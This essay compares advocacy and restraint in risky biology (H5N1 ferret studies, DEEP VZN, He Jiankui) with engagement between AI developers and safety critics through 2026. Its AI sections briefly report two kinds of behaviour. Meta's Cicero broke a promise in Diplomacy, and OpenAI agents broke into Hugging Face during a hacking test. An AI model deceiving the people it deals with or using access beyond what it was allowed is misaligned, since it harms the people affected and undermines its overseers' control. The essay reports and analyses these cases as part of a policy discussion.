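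Both groups also had leaders whom other scientists could not easily dismiss. Critics could hardly accuse Berg or Venter of misunderstanding the research or wanting to hold back biology. An outside advocate would have faced those accusations immediately, as critics of virology have in the more bitter disputes over pathogens.

The head of the bird flu laboratory has none of these reasons to hold back. He already has his grant, and many of his most respected colleagues defend the work. An advocate could tell him about Berg's phone call, but he might reply that Berg gave up only an experiment, while he would be giving up his laboratory. She would have a better chance with a scientist who is still choosing a project and has no grant to lose.

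## Influenza, virus hunting and gene-edited babies, where restraint was contested

Unlike Berg, who gave up an experiment before starting it, the influenza researchers in the longest dispute over dangerous biology had finished their experiments and sent the papers to *Science* and *Nature* before most of their critics had heard of the work.

### The ferret experiments

By 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Wild H5N1 rarely infected anyone who hadn't been near birds, but Evans gives the death rate among human cases as 59%. (Doctors probably missed many mild cases, so the true rate was almost certainly lower.)

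In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use research, made a nonbinding recommendation that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Many scientists objected, and some made sweeping claims for this kind of research. At a board meeting in 2014, a drug company executive said that firms wouldn't be able to develop antiviral drugs without it. A flu researcher said that restrictions could even affect the choice of strains for the seasonal vaccine.

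Evans explains why critics doubted such claims. A natural pandemic virus might not carry the mutations found in the laboratory, and the same mutation can have opposite effects in viruses whose other genes differ. A surveillance team that found one of the mutations in a wild duck might therefore not know how worried to be. But Evans also gives one reason not to censor papers after the research is done, which is that global preparation for pandemic flu depends on countries sharing information.

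In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months.

In this case the practitioners persuaded their overseers, and they had some new facts to offer. Early news reports had led people to expect that the airborne virus killed the ferrets, but Fouchier explained that it hadn't. A critic of engagement could also see the reversal as capture. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce that result. Both explanations could be partly true, and the vote count doesn't show how much each contributed.

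### The researchers' own pause

In January 2012, while the papers were still in dispute, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in their work on making H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and for governments to review their rules. The pause lasted about a year.

The researchers stopped voluntarily, but they did so a month after the board's recommendation and during a public outcry, so outside pressure seems to have influenced them. They still chose the terms. The pause covered one virus and one kind of change to it, bound only the people who signed, and committed them to nothing afterwards. When the pause ended in January 2013, the signatories said that work should resume wherever governments had settled their rules, and Evans lists further studies of the same kind published in 2013 and 2014.

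The US government used the time to write its first policy on dual-use research of concern. In 2013 the health department added a special review for H5N1 proposals. Neither the policy nor the review applied to laboratories without federal funding.

### Two camps and a funding pause

In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, admitted that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. One of its laboratories had also sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and workers clearing an old storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. These accidents made it hard to argue that the best laboratories don't make mistakes, though they were unrelated to the ferret experiments.

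That July, scientists including Marc Lipsitch formed the Cambridge Working Group, which called for researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Within weeks, an opposing group, Scientists for Science, whose founders included Fouchier, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that existing rules were adequate. Both groups collected signatures and asked for a meeting to discuss the issue. Scientists from the two sides later set out their answers side by side in the article discussed earlier, but still disagreed about whether to do the experiments.

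The government didn't wait for them to agree. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. Federally funded laboratories stopped under this outside pressure. NIH soon let several projects resume, including some that adapted MERS to mice so that scientists could test treatments. The pause had evidently covered work that even its supporters didn't want to stop.

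An advocate could count this as a success for the Cambridge Working Group, which had made a specific request to officials when they needed to be seen doing something. But the accidents probably mattered at least as much as the request.

### The 2017 framework and what escaped it

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review framework. A panel of federal officials would examine any proposal reasonably expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen before the department funded it. By 2019 the department had cleared flu projects from both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups. Neither man had changed his mind about the research, and both had stopped only because the funder made them and resumed when it allowed them to.

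The department sent only a handful of projects through the panel in the first five years. This might mean that scientists had stopped proposing the riskiest experiments, or that the definition was too narrow to catch them. Poste and Gillum (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, supply some evidence for the second explanation. They describe three pieces of work that didn't meet the criteria for government review before publication:

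- researchers at Boston University made a hybrid COVID virus that was less deadly to mice than the original strain but deadlier than omicron
- NIH proposed to make hybrids of the monkeypox virus to learn which genes made it more virulent
- a university team showed how to disrupt the air pressure system that keeps pathogens inside a laboratory, and posted the details online

The third example contained no pathogen, so a rule about organisms could hardly have covered it. The team had published a fix along with the problem, but Poste and Gillum would have preferred the team to tell the manufacturers first, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. They thought self-regulation had become the default because the rules were vague, hard to enforce and often limited to federally funded work.

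Gaps in oversight were wider outside the United States. Musunuri and colleagues cite an index of health security in which only 1% of countries had adequate review for research with especially dangerous pathogens. On the index's dual-use indicator, which covers oversight of research and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, the United States scored 50 out of 100, while China, India, Germany and France scored zero.

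The index measures what governments have written and set up, not what happens in laboratories, so a German scientist may be as careful as an American one. But it shows that an advocate could achieve little abroad by pointing to local rules.

### A policy that both sides could accept

In May 2024 the White House announced a new policy that would have covered more kinds of experiment. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. Neither impetus came from practitioners, but officials had consulted them for more than two years, and the practitioners' reactions reflected that.

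Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found that scientists who had warned against impeding virus research were largely optimistic about the policy. Gigi Gronvall was "cautiously optimistic" and thought officials meant to apply it thoughtfully. One critic of risky research was disappointed that the government wouldn't tell the public much about the experiments it reviewed. The policy still depended mostly on federal funding, so a private laboratory could have ignored it.

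We'll never know whether the policy would have worked, because on May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

### From the executive order to the ban

The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH refused new applications for such work and told the scientists it already funded to review their projects for any that might qualify. In June it set out how it would suspend or terminate those projects. Researchers had no say in the timing, and those who disagreed could only seek other funding.

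Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording was so broad that it could stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. Those experts were partly right. Besides the tuberculosis projects, the halted work included antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, 虎嗅网 reports.

The US government's July 2026 policy turned the order into a standing ban, with a review for borderline projects. If researchers unexpectedly produce something that may meet the definition, they must stop at once and tell their institution and funder within 24 hours. The policy also expressly includes the creation of mirror organisms.

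Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, was one of the harshest critics of the new one. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the government now called research "dangerous" even if scientists had followed every existing rule. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would have preferred spending on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM's objection is unsurprising, since it represents the people whose grants are at risk. But *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, also had doubts about the policy.

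Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows what an experiment will produce until they run it. Researchers writing in Think Global Health had complained that earlier rules made scientists predict their results to find out whether the rules applied. Under the new policy, scientists still have to predict, counting an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood" but not if experts would think it possible and highly unlikely. Two honest virologists could easily disagree about whether a 2% chance of making a virus more transmissible counts.

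### What the ban leaves out

The ban applies only to federal funding. A university that takes federal life science funding must look for dangerous research funded by others and report it every year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it. A company with no federal funding has no duties under the policy, though it could lose the chance to get funding later. The United States Government admits that ending all such research by American organisations would take a new law. The ban also doesn't cover purely computational work, such as designing a new virus in software, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people.

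Congress has considered going further. Herrin reports in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that a Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. The bill would put a new independent board in charge of approving federal funding for risky life science research, as biosafety advocates want, but it would still do little about private laboratories.

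The 2026 policy gave agencies until November 17 to explain how they would apply it. Until then, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project on hold. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes, still listed those projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. By then, some scientists had been waiting well over a year to learn whether their work was dangerous.

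Another measure works through suppliers. According to Harvard Medical School, from July 2027 scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that follow a national screening policy. A similar rule for machines that make DNA in the laboratory starts that October. Because the company checks the order, the check doesn't depend on the scientist recognising that an experiment is risky. But someone without federal money can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

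The head of the bird flu laboratory would almost certainly lose his grant under the 2026 policy. If an advocate had spent the previous ten years talking to him, she might have won better filters. The government stopped his experiment without consulting him, but it may also have stopped the tuberculosis laboratory down the corridor, and he can still seek a private donor.

### DEEP VZN

Virus hunters collect samples from wild animals to find viruses that might infect people. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN (Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses), a five-year, $125 million programme led by Washington State University. The plan was to work with up to 12 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, collect more than 800,000 samples and find 8,000 to 12,000 unknown viruses. Laboratories would then work out which seemed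 most likely to cause a pandemic.

#### The case against it

Kevin Esvelt, who later raised the alarm about mirror life, was one of the programme's most prominent critics. He worried less about the field trips than about the list of viruses they would produce. He argued in the press, and to a Senate subcommittee in 2022, that once scientists publish a virus's genome and say it could probably cause a pandemic, anyone with the right skills can try to make it.

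Musunuri and colleagues had made a more general argument against large-scale virus collection. Field workers can infect themselves, and samples can escape from laboratories. A database linking the genes of thousands of viruses to what they do could also help people engineer worse ones. The group cites work suggesting that broad surveys of animal viruses do little to prevent outbreaks, and would rather watch for new infections in people, which detects dangerous viruses later but picks out those that have started to spread.

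#### The defenders' reply

Supporters of virus hunting answer that these viruses are already infecting people who hunt, farm or live near wild animals. They would rather find one before it spreads, because a head start of even a few weeks on a test or vaccine could save many lives. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had found roughly a thousand new viruses and trained thousands of people in countries with few laboratories. USAID said DEEP VZN wouldn't include gain-of-function research.

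That assurance didn't address Esvelt's objection to identifying natural viruses. The training is a better reply, although a programme could train laboratory staff without searching for unknown viruses.

The two sides need to settle how likely it is that someone able to make a newly identified virus would release it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a wild virus has a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic, and identifying it lets governments cut that chance by a quarter, or 0.25 percentage points. Suppose identification also enables 10,000 people to make the virus. If each has a one in 10 million chance of releasing it in a given year, the added risk is about 0.1 percentage points, and the search is worthwhile. If each has a one in a million chance, the added risk is about one percentage point, and the search does four times as much harm as good. Nobody knows the actual probability,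 and the two sides could keep arguing about fieldwork without addressing it.

#### Who ended it

USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, about two years into its planned five. *The BMJ* first reported the closure that September, and also reported that White House biosecurity officials had privately questioned the programme. Republican senators had also criticised it.

Pressure on USAID, the funder, may well have decided the matter, but the public record doesn't establish this. USAID presented the decision as a matter of its own priorities, and no published document shows how its officials weighed the critics' arguments. The order of events fits the critics' account, but it would also fit if the agency had already begun to doubt its own programme. Now that the government has dismantled USAID, its former staff may be the best remaining source.

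The scientists running DEEP VZN clearly didn't make the decision, and they hadn't agreed to stop. Critics didn't need to persuade them, because one agency paid for the whole programme and only a few officials had to be convinced. Those officials had less at stake than a laboratory head, since they could spend the money on something else. The decision also didn't bind anyone outside the programme. Other funders could still pay people to collect viruses, and NIH had started its own network of centres for emerging infectious diseases in 2020.

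### What He Jiankui told other scientists

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biologist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and the biologist had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which most strains of HIV use to enter cells.

The announcement shocked the public, but several prominent American scientists in his field had known or suspected what he was planning, according to their own interviews and to emails obtained by the Associated Press and *The New York Times*.

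| Who | What He Jiankui shared | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford, his former supervisor | His ambition in 2016, then the pregnancy and the birth | Called it a bad idea, then urged him to get ethics approval and proper consent |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford, a gene-editing researcher | In early 2018, that he had a hospital's approval to go ahead | Told him it was reckless and that he should talk to senior scientists in China |
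| William Hurlbut, Stanford, an ethicist | His views on embryo editing, in long talks over about two years, but not the pregnancy | Explained the objections, and came to suspect that he was going further |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, a Nobel laureate | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected to the risk to the child and asked to be kept out of it |
| Michael Deem, Rice, his doctoral supervisor | The project itself | Said he was present when some couples gave consent; his lawyers later denied that he had done the human research |

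Mello remained an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies for months after that email. Porteus assumed his scolding had worked, because He Jiankui didn't contact him again.

#### Borrowed criteria

He Jiankui also claimed support from published ethical guidance. In 2017 the US National Academies had concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, including preventing a serious disease, having no reasonable alternative, and being open with the public. He treated the report as permission. His team also wrote its own ethical principles, which a journal published the week the news broke and later retracted.

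The project failed the Academies' conditions badly. Fertility clinics can already wash sperm so that a father with HIV doesn't pass on the virus, so the couples had a reasonable alternative. The edits didn't reproduce the natural CCR5 mutation that protects some people, but created versions of the gene that no one had studied in humans. The consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. None of it was public until the twins had been born.

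An ambitious researcher had therefore been able to take respectable language from a published standard. That doesn't make the standard a mistake, since people could use the same conditions to show exactly what he had done wrong. But nobody was responsible for checking whether he met them before he began.

#### What the inquiries found

Stanford investigated its three researchers and cleared them in April 2019. It concluded that they had taken no part in the work and had no financial or organisational ties to it. They had told He Jiankui they had serious concerns and, when he went ahead anyway, urged him to follow proper scientific practice. Rice also opened an inquiry but said little publicly about the result.

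Investigators for China's Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, evaded supervision and forged his ethics approval in pursuit of fame and profit. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. The court also punished two colleagues and confirmed that another woman had given birth to a third edited child. He left prison in 2022 and soon resumed gene-editing research.

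He Jiankui's forged approval shows how conversation can fail. Quake had given him sensible advice, and He Jiankui had promised by email to get local approval before going further. The document he then produced reassured Quake and allowed the project to continue. An advocate in Quake's position should have telephoned the hospital, because someone who wants to please his mentor and also carry on has every reason to merely appear to comply.

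None of the people He Jiankui told could stop him, and they didn't alert anyone who could, such as his university's president or the health ministry. Some later said they hadn't known whom to tell or had felt bound by confidence. China's 2003 guidelines banned implanting edited embryos but set no penalty. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

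Since 2021, Chinese criminal law has allowed up to seven years in prison, in serious cases, for implanting edited embryos. A World Health Organization expert committee has also recommended a confidential way to report such work. If the law or a reporting channel had existed in 2016, Quake could have warned He Jiankui that he risked prison, or at least reported him confidentially.

### Conversation, money and rules

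Of these cases, He Jiankui is the clearest example of someone with bad incentives whom others tried and failed to dissuade. He wanted to be first, he owned companies that might profit from the fame, and the children would bear the risk. Respected people told him directly that he was wrong. Their failure counts heavily against relying on conversation alone with someone like him, but not against talking to him at all. The conversations gave at least four people enough information to raise an alarm, which they would not have had if they had refused to speak to him.

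Control over money worked much faster in the other two cases. USAID could end DEEP VZN without convincing its scientists, and the 2014 pause stopped flu researchers who still thought they were right. Both kinds of work depend on a few large funders, because high-containment laboratories and expeditions to a dozen countries are expensive. Editing an embryo costs far less, and He Jiankui raised the money himself. An advocate deciding whether to approach a funder or talk to the researcher should find out how easily the researcher could replace the grant.

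Funding rules also restrain researchers only while the funder keeps them in place. Kawaoka and Fouchier could apply again when the pause ended, and a future president could repeal the 2026 policy as easily as this one replaced the 2024 policy. Gronvall's change of tone suggests that consultation helps restraint last. Practitioners may keep following a rule they think is reasonable even when the government stops checking, but they will wait for the next election if they think the rule exists to punish them. The 2024 policy might have tested this if it had lasted.

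Rules that bind only some laboratories can still reduce the total risk, provided that the risky work doesn't simply move elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a ban stops all dangerous experiments at laboratories that account for 75% of the risk. If none of the work moves, the ban removes 75% of the risk. If a third of it moves to private or foreign laboratories that are twice as dangerous, the ban removes only 25%. Nobody seems to have measured how much work moved after the 2014 or 2025 restrictions, so it is hard to say how well either worked.

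No one can work out a success rate from these cases either. People remember them because something went wrong or the argument became public. Berg's phone call is famous partly because he was happy to tell people about it. If Porteus had talked another scientist out of a similar plan in 2017, neither would have had much reason to mention it. If critics privately approached 20 researchers and 18 gave up their plans, reporters would write about the two who carried on, and it would look as if conversation always fails.

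## AI developers and their critics

People who want to restrain AI companies often work for them, which is rarely true of virology laboratories and their critics. Shane Legg was already worried about superintelligent machines when he co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. OpenAI's founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone, and in 2021 some of the company's safety researchers left to start Anthropic as a more cautious rival. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

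An advocate who wants these companies to slow down may therefore have friends there, a grant from one of their investors, or a job offer. These ties give her more chances to influence the companies than a critic of virology usually gets, and more ways to be captured by them. The dispute about engagement keeps returning in AI partly because it also concerns many advocates' own careers.

### Teaching every developer about harm

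Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared AI with civil engineering. Everyone who designs bridges learns to keep them standing, so engineers don't treat this as a separate specialism. Russell wants safety to be an equally ordinary part of building AI.

Bridge designers have advantages that AI developers lack, though. They know why bridges fall and how to calculate the loads, and in many places a licensed engineer must approve the design. Russell identified part of this problem early, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), when he said the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He said many of his colleagues avoided the subject because they associated it with science fiction, had more immediate projects, or took warnings as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Meanwhile,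 a small improvement could earn a company billions. Russell appealed to his colleagues' interests by arguing that society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, so reckless developers would lose the benefits they were working for.

In 2022 a user of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, took up Russell's comparison in a discussion of the drug-design software that had generated poisons. The user wanted everyone in machine learning to understand how their work could cause harm. If developers still weren't thinking seriously about this in five years, the user wrote, advocates should consider that they had failed.

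Other LessWrong users were more pessimistic that November, when Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy. Players win by persuading each other to form alliances, and sometimes by breaking them. Cicero's designers trained it to send messages that matched its current plans, but it could then change those plans. In one game it sent a message promising to keep its armies out of a region and soon moved one in.

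One participant compared Cicero to gain-of-function research and thought Meta shouldn't have tried to build it. Another, who saw few good uses for the system, called it a counterexample for anyone who still believed researchers would regulate themselves. A third, who worked on AI safety, thought the parts of Cicero that explained its plans could be useful elsewhere. But he expected researchers to keep building such systems while openly admitting that people might misuse them, so he wanted outsiders to regulate how the systems were used.

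Cicero is weak evidence for that pessimism. Several people in the discussion thought it was barely an advance, and Meta's researchers may have honestly judged it harmless. Their decision to publish a game-playing system doesn't show what they would do about a danger they believed in.

### What persuades AI researchers

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Of those who replied to a follow-up months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. These figures are encouraging for one conversation, although nobody checked the answers and "something new" could mean reading a few papers.

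Gates and Collin Burns also asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. That fits Russell's complaint about the missing framework, and suggests that an advocate without a technical background should ask a respected researcher to make the case. The ratings don't show that a researcher who likes a paper will turn down a job or delay a model. Most of the people Gates spoke to couldn't have delayed a model anyway, because a few executives make those decisions.

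### Why advocates didn't fight the companies

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental campaigners going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". He thought AI safety worked like that, and he explained why few advocates wanted to change it.

His main worry was that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt those capable of feeling shame, among which he counted DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful companies or China might overtake them. Outside pressure, like voluntary safeguards, can therefore slow careful companies more than careless ones.

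Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it builds superhuman AI first, and a careless one has a 20% chance. If the careful company has an 80% chance of winning the race, the overall risk is 8%. A campaign that slows only the careful company, and cuts its chance of winning to 50%, raises the overall risk to 12.5%. The campaign lowers the overall risk only if the delay gives researchers time to reduce both companies' risks by more than 36%. Alexander acknowledged that a long enough delay might do this.

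He also thought advocates had a lot to lose. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and some were listening to proposals for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but they might come to see advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Holly Elmore, who organises protests for the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks advocates have been too reluctant to oppose the companies openly. In 2023 she led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against its release of models that anyone could download and modify. Someone who helps run the forum LessWrong agreed that people there tended to find advocacy distasteful and that much of this was bias. But he also saw a real risk that campaigning would damage the forum's habits of careful argument.

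#### Conflict without enmity

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that advocates and companies will be in conflict, but objects to encouraging them to see each other as enemies. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), he argues that groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for agreements that would suit both. His example is a public post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, told the US Secretary of War that AI executives would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts that they would, and thinks such remarks make catastrophe more likely even when the speaker believes them.

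Some who replied thought he was asking the weaker side to disarm. If a company already treats the public as an enemy, imposing consequences may be the only way to get it to negotiate. Another person said no compromise was possible with people building something likely to destroy humanity. Someone answered that advocates could say the work was likely to destroy humanity without telling the researchers they were evil. A developer who comes to think of himself as a villain may behave like one, and people who might have persuaded him to change will stop trying.

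It seems right for safety advocates to engage with the researchers they want to constrain, and they lose little by doing so. An advocate can lobby for a law that a company hates and still talk to the company. One participant offered to talk kindly with anyone researching how to make AI more capable. Someone replied by alluding to Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

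### Taking a job at the company

Sinclair's remark applies to safety staff too, since the same employer pays them. The case for working there is that insiders see problems before the public does and can fix some of them the same week. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a larger claim for his whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a careful practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

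Only Amodei vouches for this, and he has an obvious stake. The method should also work best on companies that want the same recruits, because a developer who doesn't care about losing cautious engineers has no reason to copy anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

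An advocate considering a job at an AI company could compare the good she would do there with the harm to other plans for reducing risk. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and her work would reduce that to 9.9%. A law that would halve the risk has a 30% chance of passing. Her job does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chances by more than about two percentage points. One employee is unlikely to do that, but a safety team might if executives cite it when they tell lawmakers that the law is unnecessary.

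### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and gave competition as a reason. Few companies employ more people who worry about AI, so the decision counts against the view that insiders will hold a company back. It was also to be expected, because the pledge did not bind Anthropic's rivals.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies of anything but laissez-faire. He counted Anthropic among the "safety advocates" who had settled for modest measures, such as transparency laws.

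In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Other companies then admitted to similar incidents. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

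#### What the evaluators got

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. The table draws on press reports and the evaluators' own accounts.

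| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own task |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Some internal models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who lack prior approval |
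| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several people who thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from. Readers need not rely on Korbak,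 who may be angry with his former employer, because they can compare the pledge with the published terms. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Anthropic's terms are better, but according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and Anthropic made concessions in negotiations. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, and some need the company's approval to publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

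Money is another weak point. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admitted that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It also announced that it and Accenture, a consultancy that earns money by helping businesses use AI, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. At OpenAI, Goodfire will work mainly for the company's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

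#### Whether anyone slowed down

An earlier invitation to METR shows that access can produce findings outsiders could hardly have reached. METR had spent part of the year reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own. He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot, partly to avoid showing other companies how to speed up, and that this made METR's work harder to check.

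At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more and notes that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company that had just sold shares to the public, but it was small compared with the acceleration. A company working at twice last year's speed could do nothing for six weeks and still get about 77% more done than last year. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that Anthropic had also released two new frontier models in November.

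Anthropic also plans to test a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so he seems willing to accept a much longer wait if his rivals must accept it too, as the argument for common standards predicts.

### The least willing developers

Engagement made the most progress with Anthropic, whose founders already agreed with much of what advocates wanted, and some progress with OpenAI. By early December, neither Meta nor Elon Musk's xAI seems to have announced evaluators with comparable access.

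In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so the accord nominally covered developers whom advocates had failed to persuade. But it is voluntary, and a company can satisfy it by doing much less than Altman had promised. OpenAI described its programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, and feared that the accord had replaced it.

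Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by law, which addresses the bias that arises when developers choose whether to take part better than the accord does. The law's effect will depend on what auditors must examine and who judges the result. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could game one too. A federal law might also override state rules. Amodei opposes that and wants federal requirements to be a minimum that states can exceed.

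Amodei proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. The government could block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. He says that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, and so concedes that setting a good example can't protect people from a developer who ignores it.

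Few others had embraced the plan by early December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics thought the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

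### Incidents or years of dialogue

The timing suggests that the summer's incidents mattered more than further talks would have. Advocates had been talking to these companies for about a decade, and in February the most sympathetic company weakened its main promise. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, that company and its largest rival were promising to let outsiders in. Voters and prosecutors had also become involved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected regulation to become more likely once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

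The attack doesn't explain why the companies chose embedded evaluators, since they could have responded just by hiring more security staff. Outside testers had spent years working with them, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) shows that the company invited outsiders to test its models before the attack. Evaluators knew from that work what they were missing. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could never have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. METR could start work at Anthropic in October partly because the two organizations already knew each other.

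Anthropic's example probably mattered as well, since Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's. We can't tell whether Altman would have made his pledge, or Amodei would have written his essay, without the attack. The employees' letter doesn't help separate the causes, because it dates from the same month as the attack.

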